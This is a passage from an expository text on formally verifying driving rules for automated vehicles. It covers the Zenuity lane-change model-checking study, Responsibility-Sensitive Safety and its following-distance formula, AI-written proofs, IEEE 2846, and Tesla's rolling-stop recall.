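In 150 simulated scenarios built from recorded traffic, the planner complied with the safety and traffic rules about as well as the recorded human drivers on average. It did worse on some rules, including the speed limit, where its compliance was 2.3 percentage points lower. Unlike a learned policy, it also logs how far it violated each rule in every cycle, so an engineer can review the violations afterwards.

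### Ranking outcomes that nobody knows yet

The double-line example assumed that the car knew no one was coming. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, notes that the original rulebooks can judge a trajectory only once it is clear what everyone else did. The paper's extension gives each rule a risk measure, such as the average or the worst case, and a threshold below which all trajectories count as equally acceptable. It also models how the car's choice affects other people. For example, a pedestrian is more likely to step out in front of a car that is slowing down.

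The measure of harm can matter as much as the ranking of rules, because two planners with the same rulebook can act differently if one uses the average impact speed and the other uses the worst case. Suppose that staying in the lane would definitely cause an impact at 20 km/h, while crossing the double line carries a 2% chance of a head-on impact at 100 km/h with a vehicle hidden by a bend. The average impact speed is 20 km/h for staying and 2 km/h for crossing, so the first planner crosses the line. The worst case is 20 km/h for staying and 100 km/h for crossing, so the second planner stays in its lane.

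Wongpiromsarn proves that the extended ranking contains no cycles, such as *a* better than *b*, *b* better than *c* and *c* better than *a*. Censi and colleagues prove that ranking two previously unranked rules, merging rules of equal rank or adding a new rule at the very bottom never reverses an existing preference. Adding a rule anywhere else may reverse one, and a new safety rule would normally belong near the top. After such an addition, engineers have to check the old decisions again.

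These proofs concern the form of the ranking, so they would also hold for a rulebook that put comfort above human life. nuTonomy's cars ran on about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in roughly a dozen priority groups. They considered every priority open to debate except putting human safety at the top. They thought regulators rather than engineers should settle the priorities that concern safety and liability, after a public discussion. Until that happens, developers set the priorities themselves. The Torc prototype, for example, puts the time gap to other vehicles in its lowest tier, below comfort, although German law requires a safe following distance.

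## Model checking a lane-change program at Zenuity

The conflict checks in the previous section worked on rules that researchers had already written as formulas, but in a company's software the rules are often scattered through ordinary program code. In *Verification of Decision Making Software in an Autonomous Vehicle*, Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian (2019) examined such code at Zenuity, a Swedish developer of automated-driving software. They used three methods to check a lane-change module, then still in development, against one safety requirement. The module had a dangerous fault that let the car signal right, check for traffic on the right and then move left.

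### How the module works

The module, called the Lateral State Manager, receives one of three requests from a strategic planner (change left, change right or no request). It issues commands to a path planner, which works out the movement. A lane change lasts much longer than a single decision, so the module keeps track of its progress by always being in one of a small set of states, such as "Finished" for a completed lane change.

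The car's software calls the module once per cycle. On each call, the module reads its inputs and runs the code for its current state, which may move it to another state. Selvaraj and colleagues published a short excerpt of this code, with some names disguised. It runs when the module is in state A:

| Code | Effect |
|---|---|
| `var.direction = laneChangeRequest` | stores the request as the direction |
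| `var.x = false` and `var.y = false` | resets two variables |
| `if laneChangeRequest != NoRequest` | tests whether the planner wants a lane change |
| `var.state = StateB` | if so, moves to state B |

The same code can be written as two rules:

- G1: IF in state A AND the request is left or right THEN store the request, reset *x* and *y*, and move to state B.
- G2: IF in state A AND there is no request THEN store "no request", reset *x* and *y*, and stay in state A.

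Computer scientists call such rules guarded transitions, where the guard is the condition that must hold before the program can take the step. The Waterloo engine considers every rule in every scene and chooses the most cautious manoeuvre. In the Zenuity program, only the rules for the current state can apply, so most pairs of rules never apply at the same time.

G1 and G2 are consistent, because no request satisfies both guards. They are also complete for state A, because every request satisfies one of them. The rule checkers of the 1980s would have found nothing wrong with these guards, but the module had a fault that took several steps to appear.

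### Signalling right and moving left

In 2017, researchers tested whether the module always moved the car into the lane that the planner requested, and found that it did not. The 2019 study instead required that whenever the car changes lane, it must move to the side it is indicating. Selvaraj and colleagues chose this requirement because they wanted one whose violation is definitely unsafe. A car that signals right and moves left gives the drivers on its left no warning, and the module has checked the wrong lane.

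The new requirement doesn't cover everything the old one did. If the planner asks for a change to the right and the car signals and moves left, the car breaks the old requirement but satisfies the new one.

Selvaraj and colleagues do not explain which lines of code caused the fault. An invented third rule shows how one like it could arise:

- G3: IF in state B AND the lane on the indicated side is clear THEN move to the side of the latest request.

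Suppose the planner requests a change to the right. G1 fires and stores "right", and the car signals right. Before the next call, the planner changes its request to left. The lane on the right is clear, so G3 fires and the car moves left. G3 should have used the stored direction instead of the latest request, but someone reading the two rules separately could easily overlook this. A test drive would reveal the error only if the planner changed its request between the two calls.

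### An exhaustive search with Supremica

The study shows how three methods handle a fault that the 2017 check had already found, but it doesn't show how well each would find an unknown one.

One method comes from supervisory control theory, a branch of control engineering. Engineers normally use it to build a supervisor, a component that stops a system from taking steps that would break a specification. Selvaraj and colleagues used the theory only to check the lane-change program, with a tool called Supremica.

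Supremica needs a model of the program as a state machine with variables, so the researchers translated the MATLAB code by hand. For the excerpt above, one event updates the inputs, three alternative events each set the request to one of its possible values, another event stores the direction and resets *x* and *y*, and a last one tests the guard. The model of the whole module had 76 locations (points that execution can reach), 113 events, 144 transitions and 20 variables.

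The researchers wrote the requirement as a second, very small state machine. When a lane change finishes, this machine compares the side the car indicated with the side it moved to. If the two differ, the machine enters a state it cannot leave. Supremica then checks whether the combined system can get stuck. They built the model so that it gets stuck only if the module breaks the requirement.

The combined model had 1,522,117 reachable states, each a different combination of locations and variable values. Supremica took less than a second to find that the system could get stuck, and it returned a counterexample of 43 events leading to the wrong lane change. If it had found no such path, the result would have held for every sequence of requests the model allows, however long.

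The comparison happens only when a lane change finishes. If the module can abandon a change halfway, the car could start moving to the wrong side and then return to its lane without the check reporting anything.

### The same fault in TLA+

TLA+ is a language for describing a system with formulas. The engineer states how the system may start and which steps it may take. A prime marks a variable's value after a step, so *direction′* = *request* means that the step stores the request as the direction. A model checker called TLC then looks for a reachable state that breaks an invariant, a condition that must hold in every state. The invariant here was:

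not (state = Finished and indicated side ≠ side of the lane change).

The hand translation into TLA+ took 250 lines and again had 20 variables. TLC found a state that broke the invariant and returned a trace of five steps, compared with 43 events in Supremica's. The TLA+ trace is probably shorter because each step covers a whole function, while the Supremica model uses several events for the same code. The shorter trace is quicker to read, but Supremica's follows the program more closely.

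This check has the same limitation as Supremica's, because the invariant also applies only in the "Finished" state.

### What SPARK could not prove

SPARK is a restricted version of Ada, a programming language for safety-critical software, and comes with tools that prove properties of the code. The engineer gives each procedure a contract with a precondition, which states what is true when the procedure starts, and a postcondition, which states what must be true when it ends. The tools convert the contracts into logical formulas and try to prove them for all permitted inputs.

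Selvaraj and colleagues rewrote the module in SPARK and kept its structure. For the excerpt, the precondition is that the module is in state A, and the postcondition is that the direction equals the request and the module is in state A or B. This contract is correct but weak, because a procedure that never left state A could also satisfy it. The contract therefore can't support a proof that depends on when the module leaves state A.

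The researchers first wrote a single contract for the whole module, but it was not enough to prove the requirement. They then gave the individual procedures their own contracts and added the requirement to the contract of the procedure that runs when a lane change is complete. The tools proved most of the contracts automatically, but reported that a few might fail, including the one with the requirement.

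Such a warning can mean that the code is wrong or that the contracts leave out a fact the proof needs. Earlier calls to the module determine both the indicated side and the side of the lane change, so the contracts along the way would have to state that the two match. SPARK's counterexamples did not show which was the case. The warning was in the right place, but an engineer without the other results would have had to study the code to find out whether the car could move the wrong way.

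Selvaraj and colleagues found it inefficient to add contracts to finished code. They recommend breaking the requirement down into contracts first and then writing code to satisfy them. They also point out that SPARK is good at finding errors that crash a program, such as division by zero. Including such errors in the other two models would make those models much more complicated.

The researchers don't report how many hours any of the methods took. In their experience, learning the tools was easier than choosing the right level of detail and stating the requirement precisely. Supremica and TLA+ don't connect to the usual development tools, so engineers would have to update the model by hand whenever the code changed. The counterexamples were the most useful for the effort involved, and the researchers suggest turning them into ordinary tests.

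### The gap between the model and the code

Supremica and TLC check a model that a person wrote after reading the code, so a proof about the model may not hold for the code. If that person typed "equals" instead of "does not equal" in the excerpt's guard, the model would leave state A only when nobody has asked for a lane change. The checker could then report faults that the car doesn't have, or miss real ones because the model never reaches them.

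A false alarm is easier to detect than a missed fault, because a counterexample contains a sequence of inputs that an engineer can feed to the real program to see whether it fails. If the checker finds no fault, the engineer has no such inputs to test. SPARK avoids any mismatch between the checked program and the real one when the car runs the SPARK program itself, but Zenuity's module was written in MATLAB and the SPARK version was another hand translation.

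The model also makes assumptions about the rest of the car, such as that the request could take any of its three values at each update. If the real planner never produces some sequences of requests, a counterexample that relies on one of them cannot happen on the road. A more detailed model of the planner and the traffic would remove such false alarms but add many more states to search. The path planner and the steering involve continuous motion, which needs the kind of proof described in the next section.

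*Experiences from Large-Scale Model Checking* (Fritzsch, Schmid and Wagner, 2020) describes a larger model, with about 1,500 lines and 69 state variables, of the logic that switches a vehicle to a backup mode when components fail. The researchers, from the University of Stuttgart and BMW, wanted to prove that the vehicle could withstand any one or two failures. They wrote the model from a specification that component suppliers also use, so a proof covers the specified design but not a supplier's software, which may differ from it. Each step of the model represents 10 milliseconds, so the model doesn't show the order of events within a step. The researchers warn that such simplifications can hide some failures and introduce others that the real system doesn't have.

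Mistakes in a model can produce a proof that a faulty design is safe. *Safety Proofs for Automated Driving using Formal Methods* (Selvaraj, 2022), a doctoral thesis that includes the Zenuity study, offers guidelines and methods for finding such mistakes.

### Learning the model from the program

Having software build the model can also reduce the risk. Selvaraj, Farooqui and colleagues (2022), in *Automatically Learning Formal Models from Autonomous Driving Software*, did this for the same lane-change module using active automata learning. The learning software runs the program with different inputs, records what it does and constructs a matching state machine. This doesn't change how the car drives, unlike training a learned policy.

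The researchers tried two algorithms. One, L*, sends the program sequences of inputs, builds a state machine that fits the responses, and then looks for a sequence for which the state machine and the program give different responses. It never finished, and its longest run ran out of memory after 13 hours and about 500,000 queries. Another implementation of L* also ran out of memory.

The main obstacle was the number of possible inputs. The module's decisions depended on ten yes/no answers from other parts of the software and on the three-valued request, which gives 2^10 × 3 = 3,072 combinations. The researchers could rule out half of them, leaving 1,536. They estimated the number of queries as the number of inputs times the cube of the number of states, which is 1,536 × 6³ = 331,776 for a machine with six states.

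The other algorithm, the Modular Plant Learner, finished in 68 seconds. It reads the module's variables directly, so it can recognise a state it has already visited. It keeps a list of states to explore, tries every possible input in each one, adds any new states to the list and stops when the list is empty. The resulting model had 37 states and 687 transitions. Merging states with the same future behaviour left six. The module's own design had seven, but two of them behaved alike. The learned model also contained the known fault, so a checker could have found it there.

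Before the learning started, Selvaraj and colleagues manually replaced the calls to other parts of the software with free yes/no inputs. In their example, one of these calls received the lane-change request, but the input that replaced it doesn't depend on the request. If that call checked whether the requested lane was clear, the learned model would not show which lane the car had checked. They acknowledge that the replacement isn't valid in general, but consider it acceptable here because of how the modules interact.

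The researchers also had to specify which inputs can have an effect in each state. If they wrongly excluded an input, the algorithm would never try it, and any fault it triggers would be missing from the model. Selvaraj's thesis describes the approach as a proof of concept. Its practical advantage is that once someone has prepared the code, the software can learn a new model after each code change if the connections to other modules stay the same.

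### What AI-written proofs change

Formal verification used to take years of expert work, but AI has greatly reduced the effort. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which the AI model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The title of Smith (2026), *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, gives the scale.

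These proofs apply to the compiled code, which is the instructions the processor runs. They avoid the main weakness of the Zenuity checks because nobody had to write a simplified model of each library by hand. They still rely on a model of the processor and the operating system. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 entry points into the libraries, for inputs under 64 megabytes.

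The proofs show that the programs don't crash or misuse memory. Zenuity's module could pass such a check and still contain its fault, because a program can keep running while it sends a car to the wrong side. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that faults in a program's logic rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect.

Finding the lane-change fault requires a statement of what the program should do. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, explains that existing tests supplied this statement for the no-crash proofs. It adds that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a data-compression format, follows the format's published standard. For a lane-change module, engineers would have to write many of the requirements themselves.

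An AI that makes mistakes can still produce reliable proofs. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that a small proof-checking program rejects any invalid proof, and the AI has to try again. But the proof checker can't verify whether the requirement is right or whether a model matches the code. If an AI translated Zenuity's module into TLA+ and got a guard wrong, TLC would check the wrong model.

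*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes how an engineer at Anthropic had an AI model translate a software toolkit into formal languages, including TLA+. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of fixes. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that sells verification, agree that the bugs were real but argue that such a run doesn't show that the remaining code is correct. They think the hard part is now choosing the specification, the model and its assumptions.

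At Zenuity, the Supremica check took less than a second, so a faster proof would have saved almost no time. AI could have saved more time on the three hand translations and the missing SPARK contracts. But even a complete proof of the 2019 requirement would not have ruled out the car signaling and moving left after the planner had requested a move to the right.

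## Responsibility-Sensitive Safety: a few rules with a proof

The checks at Zenuity covered a program that moves between a few distinct states. Whether a car can stop in time depends on distances and speeds that vary continuously, so no search can visit every case. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) deals with these cases using a few rules and a mathematical proof. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed RSS in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* while at Mobileye, an Israeli developer of driver-assistance and automated-driving systems.

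Responsibility-Sensitive Safety was meant as an alternative to proving safety through test mileage. Human drivers in the United States have about one fatal accident per million hours of driving. To show statistically that an automated car is a thousand times safer, a developer would have to drive it for about a billion hours, or 30 billion miles at 30 mph, and repeat the test after every change to the planning software.

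No set of rules can keep a car out of every accident. On a busy motorway, a car with traffic on all sides cannot escape if the surrounding cars steer into it. RSS therefore aims to guarantee only that the car never causes an accident. It is an interpretation of the duty of care, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues started from five common-sense rules: do not hit anyone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, do not insist on your right of way, be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another. Most of their work replaces these phrases with definitions that a computer can evaluate.

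### Dangerous situations and prescribed responses

RSS compares the car with one other road user at a time and measures the gap between them lengthwise (along the lane) and sideways (across it). A lengthwise gap is safe if the rear car could still stop in time after the front car braked as hard as the rules allow. A sideways gap is safe if the two cars could accelerate towards each other during the response time, then brake sideways, and still have a small margin left. The margin is needed because no car drives perfectly straight.

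A situation is dangerous only if both gaps are unsafe, since two cars can't collide unless they are close in both directions. Cars driving side by side have no lengthwise gap at all, but they are in no danger while the sideways gap is safe. For cars travelling the same way, the basic rules are:

- D1: IF both gaps are unsafe AND the lengthwise gap was the last to become unsafe THEN the rear car brakes at a set rate or harder.
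- D2: IF both gaps are unsafe AND the sideways gap was the last to become unsafe THEN both cars stop moving towards each other sideways.

Each car has a response time before it must act, and its acceleration must stay within a limit during that time. Under D1, the front car also must not brake harder than a stated maximum, and a rear car that has stopped must not move again until the situation is no longer dangerous.

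The last gap to become too small indicates how the danger arose. If a car drifts towards its neighbour, the sideways gap is the last to become too small, and D2 requires the car to stop drifting. If a car closes in on the one ahead, the lengthwise gap is the last, and D1 requires the car behind to brake.

At junctions, the rules also take account of priority. A car without priority is at a safe distance if it can still stop before entering the other car's route. A car with a green light has priority, but it must still brake for someone who is stuck in the junction if it has enough room to do so.

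The two-part test is still in use. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies it from the viewpoint of a single car, because a developer doesn't control the other cars.

### Deriving the following distance

Suppose one car follows another in the same lane. Let *v* be the rear car's speed, *w* the front car's speed, *t* the response time, *a* the rear car's maximum acceleration, *b* the minimum rate at which the rear car will brake, and *B* the maximum rate at which the front car will brake.

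In the worst case, the front car brakes at *B* immediately, while the rear car accelerates at *a* for the whole response time and then brakes at only *b*.

1. During the response time, the rear car covers *vt* + ½*at*² and reaches a speed of *v* + *at*.
2. It then needs another (*v* + *at*)²/(2*b*) to stop.
3. The front car covers *w*²/(2*B*) before it stops.

The gap has to make up the difference, so the minimum following distance is

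*vt* + ½*at*² + (*v* + *at*)²/(2*b*) − *w*²/(2*B*),

or zero if this is negative.

Comparing the stopping points is enough as long as *b* is smaller than *B*. If the two cars ever have the same speed, the front car is slower from then on, and the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest at the start or at the end. If the front car is stationary and the rear car doesn't accelerate, the formula becomes *vt* + *v*²/(2*b*), which is the condition in the stop-line rule from the introduction.

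Now suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 seconds, a maximum acceleration of 2 m/s², and braking rates of 4 m/s² for the rear car and 8 m/s² for the front car. The distance is

10 + 0.25 + 441/8 − 400/16 = 10 + 0.25 + 55.125 − 25 ≈ 40.4 metres,

or about two seconds of driving. The table shows how it varies when one value changes.

| Change | Minimum distance |
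|---|---|
| None | 40.4 m |
| Rear car brakes at 3 m/s² | 58.8 m |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² | 22.0 m |
| Front car brakes at 10 m/s² | 45.4 m |
| Response takes 1 second | 56.5 m |
| Front car can stop instantly | 65.4 m |

The proof offers little protection if the values it assumes are wrong. If the car keeps a distance of 40.4 metres but a wet road limits its braking to 3 m/s², in the worst case it hits the car in front at 10.5 m/s (about 38 km/h). This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes that the car can brake harder.

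### Why cars that obey the rules do not collide

The proof uses induction. It shows that a car that is safe at one moment stays safe until a later moment when the same argument can start again. For a car following another, the steps are:

1. The rear car sets off only when the situation is not dangerous.
2. While the situation stays that way, there is no collision, because two cars that touch are by definition in a dangerous situation.
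3. If the lengthwise gap shrinks to the minimum distance, the rear car responds as D1 requires. The derivation above shows that it can stop without touching the front car.
4. The response ends when the gap is safe again or the rear car has stopped. A stopped car waits until the gap is safe. Either way, the argument returns to the beginning.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues apply the same reasoning to every pair of cars, using both D1 and D2, and conclude that if all cars obey the rules, none of them collide. The result depends on several assumptions:

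- Every car obeys the rules.
- The front car never brakes harder than *B* and doesn't roll backwards.
- The rear car responds within time *t*, accelerates at no more than *a* until then, and can brake at *b*, which is smaller than *B*.
- The measured positions and speeds are correct.
- The lanes all follow the same course. Junctions and car parks need further definitions.

A car may have to respond to several others at once. D1 and D2 only require it to brake or to stop moving sideways, so following the strictest limit satisfies the rest. The rules are therefore consistent by design, and showing this doesn't require a search like Becker's. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show that the rules could easily become inconsistent if another one required the front car to speed up when someone approached fast from behind. A car with a slow vehicle ahead and a fast one behind would then have to brake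 and accelerate at the same time.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a machine-checked proof of the lengthwise part of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. The proof was done in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine decisions with continuous motion. The project then turned the verified model into Python code through steps that preserve the proof, avoiding the hand translation that weakened the Zenuity checks.

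The theorem covers cars that obey the rules, but someone still has to show that a particular car obeys them. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, considers this hard for planners that include machine learning. Each of the many types of situation also needs its own rule and proof. Hasuo suggests using the rules as a runtime check that takes over from the planner when necessary, so that even an incomplete set helps in the situations it covers. Once proved, a rule stays proved, so the set can grow over the years.

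### Proving that a car reaches its goal

A car can obey RSS and still fail to reach its destination. For example, it may have to cross a busy lane and stop at a marked point on the hard shoulder. If it waits for a large gap, it may drive past the point, and if it speeds up to merge ahead of another car, it may be going too fast to stop there.

*Goal-Aware RSS for Complex Scenarios via Program Logic* (Hasuo, Eberhart and colleagues, 2022) extends RSS to rules that guarantee the vehicle both stays safe and reaches its goal. It adapts Floyd–Hoare logic, a method for proving what a program does. Each statement consists of a manoeuvre, a condition that holds before it and a condition that holds afterwards, to which the paper adds a safety condition that must hold throughout. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) explains how to combine such proofs. If one manoeuvre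 leads from condition A to condition B, and the next leads from B to C, then the two in sequence lead from A to C.

*Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) describes how to derive the conditions for the same pull-over task by working backwards from the goal. Suppose the final manoeuvre is to brake to a stop from 10 m/s at 4 m/s². This takes 12.5 metres, so the lane change before it has to end at least 12.5 metres short of the marked point. That requirement becomes the goal of the lane change, which is then used to derive a requirement for the manoeuvre before it. Working back to the first manoeuvre gives a condition that the car can check before it commits to the whole sequence.

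The guarantee of arrival assumes that the other cars keep a constant speed, which real drivers often don't. In *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving*, Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues (2023) therefore added a fallback: if another car changes speed, the automated car switches to the original RSS rules. It may then miss its stopping point, but they proved that it still doesn't collide, provided that no one runs into it from behind. In principle, the car could keep switching between the two sets of rules and never arrive, so they propose capping the number of switches or adding a timer.

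They tested the design in simulation with a research planner from Mazda. There were no collisions, and the automated car reached its stopping point whenever the other cars didn't brake. In one run, another car braked for half a second. The automated car fell back to the original rules, then resumed its plan and merged ahead of the car in the next lane. When the braking lasted two seconds, merging ahead was no longer safe, so the automated car merged behind and still reached its stopping point.

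### Brakes, tyres and ice

The following distance depends on the braking rates of both cars, which the rear car can only estimate. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) examines this problem. Intel, whose test fleet with Mobileye used RSS, funded the work. The front car may have better tyres or brakes than expected, and the rear car's brakes may be wet, worn or overheated. Hills also affect braking, as do bends, because a tyre that is using grip to turn has less left for braking. Two cars on the same stretch of road can also have different grip if one is driving on cleared tracks and the other is on the ice beside them.

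Koopman and colleagues also found a case the original formula misses because it assumes the front car can brake harder than the rear car. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, and the rear car can brake at 8 m/s² but the front car at only 3. With the other values as before, the formula gives a minimum distance of zero, because the rear car stops much sooner. But before the rear car becomes the slower of the two, it gains 1.25 metres, so if the gap is smaller than that, they collide while both are still moving. Koopman and colleagues added a term for such cases.

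They then calculated following distances for two cars at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) under different braking conditions. The distances range from 1.4 metres, when the rear car brakes very well and the front car poorly, to 727 metres, when the rear car is on ice and there is no limit on how hard the front car can brake. A car that always kept 727 metres back would be useless on a dry road.

Their solution is to divide the ODD into many "micro-ODDs", each with its own limits on braking and its own proof. One might cover driving at 54 to 56 mph on a fairly flat, dry dual carriageway, and another icy hills. The car estimates which micro-ODD it is in and keeps the corresponding distance. It can also take hints into account. A bridge in near-freezing weather may be icy even if the sensors detect no ice, and a child may follow a ball that rolls into the street.

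The proof for each micro-ODD is as strong as before, but it applies only if the car has picked the right micro-ODD. Koopman and colleagues acknowledge that this choice remains uncertain. Their method makes the uncertainty easier to locate, but it can still fail if the car hits a patch of ice halfway through braking.

### Wrong measurements

The rules also need accurate positions and speeds. In the 40.4-metre example, if the car measures the front car's speed as 22 metres per second when it is really 20, the calculated minimum distance falls to 35.1 metres. When the maximum error is known, the car can use the least favourable value within that limit. Hasuo reports work on rules that systematically tolerate perception errors.

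A margin doesn't help if perception misses a vehicle altogether. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore propose using at least two independent sensing systems that can each detect any object. If each system missed a dangerous object once in 100,000 hours, and the misses were unrelated, both would miss one together about once in 10 billion hours. They estimate that developers could validate such a design with about 100,000 hours of recorded data. The estimate depends on the systems failing independently, but heavy snow, for instance, may affect several sensors at once.

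### Drivers who break the rules

When other drivers break the rules, RSS no longer guarantees that no collision will happen, but it still assigns responsibility to any driver who failed to make the required response. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model*, which applies the rules to situations that precede real crashes, predicts that automated cars would be responsible for accidents a thousand times less often than human-driven ones. They could still be involved in many more accidents that others cause.

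RSS requires an automated car to try to avoid a collision even when someone else would be at fault. If another car fails to respond, the automated car must look for an evasive manoeuvre, such as braking or swerving, that would prevent the collision if the other driver carried on as before and would not break the rules towards anyone else. This duty reduces the harm from bad driving, but there may be no such manoeuvre.

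There can even be an accident for which nobody involved is responsible. Suppose car A is following car B at 30 metres per second, and B swerves at the last moment around a stationary car, C. Even braking at 10 m/s², A needs 45 metres to stop, and it can't swerve if another car is alongside. RSS allows A to assume that B was keeping a safe distance from whatever was ahead of it, because drivers on a busy motorway don't leave enough room to stop for a hidden obstacle. A therefore hits C despite obeying the rules. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concede that it is unclear whether B can be blamed, since it broke the rules but didn't touch anyone.

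### Gaps that other drivers fill

On a busy road, a 40-metre gap encourages other drivers to pull in. If one pulls in 20 metres ahead of the automated car at the same speed, the car has to brake until the gap is safe again, and by then there may be room for another driver. Human drivers often keep much shorter distances.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues recognised that assuming a higher value for the front car's braking makes the proof hold in more cases but makes the car drive more cautiously. They wanted regulators to settle on reasonable values, which could differ for robots and people and for dry and icy roads. A developer can also shorten the gap by having the car brake harder. At 6 m/s² instead of 4, the distance in the example falls from 40.4 to 22.0 metres, but passengers and the traffic behind would have to cope with the harder braking.

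Hasuo lists other ways to make the rules less restrictive, such as allowing a swerve as a response or taking turn signals into account. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) uses a different model to judge responsibility in tests, with RSS only as an additional check. Its main model brakes gradually as the risk rises, which resembles human braking more closely than a switch between "safe" and "unsafe" does.

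### IEEE 2846: which assumptions to make

Because so much depends on what a car may assume about others, the engineering association IEEE developed a standard for these assumptions, published as IEEE 2846-2022 (IEEE, 2022). Weast, a co-author of the work on friction, chaired the working group for over two years before Francesca Favaro of the robotaxi company Waymo took over as acting chair.

According to the IEEE working group's page, *WG*, the standard defines, for a set of driving scenarios, the minimum assumptions about other road users' reasonably foreseeable behaviour that developers must consider in their safety models. When one car follows another, for example, a developer has to consider how hard the front car might brake. An IEEE white paper shows how to apply the standard to formal safety models in general, not only RSS.

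IEEE 2846 does not fix the numbers that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to set. One developer could assume that the front car brakes at no more than 6 m/s² and another 8 m/s², so their minimum distances in the earlier example would be 32.0 and 40.4 metres. A companion document, 3321-2024 (IEEE, 2024), describes how to choose such values, update them as a scenario unfolds and validate them. The working group warns that following it "does not guarantee the safety of the overall system". An amendment, 2846a-2025, extends the standard to more scenarios and types of road user.

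### RSS at Mobileye in 2025 and 2026

Mobileye still lists RSS among its core technologies. Its *AV Safety* page reports that in May 2026 the German testing company TÜV SÜD certified its safety approach for Level 4, at which a car drives itself within its ODD without a human ready to take over. The certificate covers the company's approach and does not prove that its cars obey D1 and D2. In June 2026, Mobileye's *Autonomous Driving* page announced plans for its own robotaxi business, in which any wrong assumption about braking would affect Mobileye as an operator as well as a supplier.

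RSS is only one part of Mobileye's case for safety. *New safety architecture for autonomous driving* summarises a paper by Shalev-Shwartz, Shashua and three Mobileye colleagues that sets two requirements. The average time between system failures must be at least as long as the corresponding figure for human drivers, and the system must take no unreasonable risks, with the provider disclosing which risks it considers reasonable. The RSS parameters suit the second requirement because a developer who publishes a limit of 8 m/s² for the front car's braking discloses that its own car isn't prepared for harder braking. The first requirement needs statistics, because a proof about rules can't establish how often sensors or computers fail.

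Other developers can use the RSS distances without adopting the rest of RSS. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado, 2026), a paper from Torc Robotics, treats thresholds derived from RSS as one option for measuring whether a vehicle keeps a safe distance.

Mobileye is also adding software that uses more than distances and speeds. Schwiger (2026), in *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems*, reports that Shashua, the company's chief executive, described a slower layer that interprets context, above the fast layer that finds open lanes and computes trajectories in real time. The RSS checks are simple arithmetic and would fit in the fast layer. The slower layer could respond to a ball rolling into the road before any child is visible, when D1 and D2 do not yet require braking.

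## Rules that failed on public roads: Tesla, Cruise and Waymo

The distance rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety don't cover a car that rolls through an empty junction, a car that has just hit somebody, or a car at an unpowered traffic light. Tesla, Cruise and Waymo, respectively, had to explain these cases to regulators, and their filings describe the condition and the action in each. Tesla's rule was wrong. Cruise's car applied a reasonable rule to a situation it had misclassified. Waymo's cars behaved in a way that works for one car but not for hundreds that meet the same condition on the same evening.

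### Tesla's rolling stop

In October 2020, Tesla sent a software update to the drivers who were trying out Full Self-Driving Beta, its driver-assistance software. The update let the car pass an all-way stop, a junction with a stop sign on every approach, without halting. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which the company filed with the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), lists seven conditions:

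1. The function is enabled in the software's settings.
2. The car is approaching an all-way stop.
3. It is travelling below 5.6 mph (9 km/h).
4. It detects no relevant moving cars near the junction.
5. It detects no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there.
6. Visibility on the approach is sufficient.
7. Every road into the junction has a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

If all seven held, the car went through at up to 5.6 mph. If any failed, it came to a complete stop. Tesla did not publish the code, but at an all-way stop the description amounts to two rules:

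- T1: IF the other six conditions hold THEN drive through without halting.
- T2: IF any of the other six conditions fails THEN stop completely.

Six yes/no conditions give 2^6 = 64 situations. T1 applies to one of them and T2 to the other 63, so the rules have no gaps or conflicts, and the ONCOCIN checker would have passed them.

A consistency check finds the fault only if someone adds the law as another rule: IF there is a stop sign THEN halt before entering the junction. Rolling through a stop sign violates most state laws, according to Motor Authority. T1 and the legal rule can apply at the same time, and a car cannot both halt and not halt, so a check like Becker's would report a conflict.

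Tesla had evidently chosen this behaviour, since it called the function "rolling stop" and gave it a setting, so the company would have learned little from the report. A solver can only detect that a choice breaks the law, and somebody still has to decide that the law takes priority.

The conditions look like an attempt to make the exception safe. The limit of 5.6 mph is 2.5 metres per second, which is probably the round number in the code. With a response time of half a second and braking at 4 m/s², a car at that speed stops in about two metres. Tesla knew of no collisions or injuries, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that "there were no safety issues", as Insurance Journal (2022) reported. But the recall report does not give the number of times cars used the function, so the lack of known crashes is weak evidence.

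Conditions 4 and 5 also depend on the car detecting nothing. If the cameras miss a cyclist, T1 fires, just as closed-world reasoning lets a car go when perception has missed a vehicle with priority. The visibility condition helps when a parked van blocks the view, but not when the software misses a cyclist in plain sight. Condition 4 covers only moving cars, but at an all-way stop the relevant car may be stopped at its own line, about to set off.

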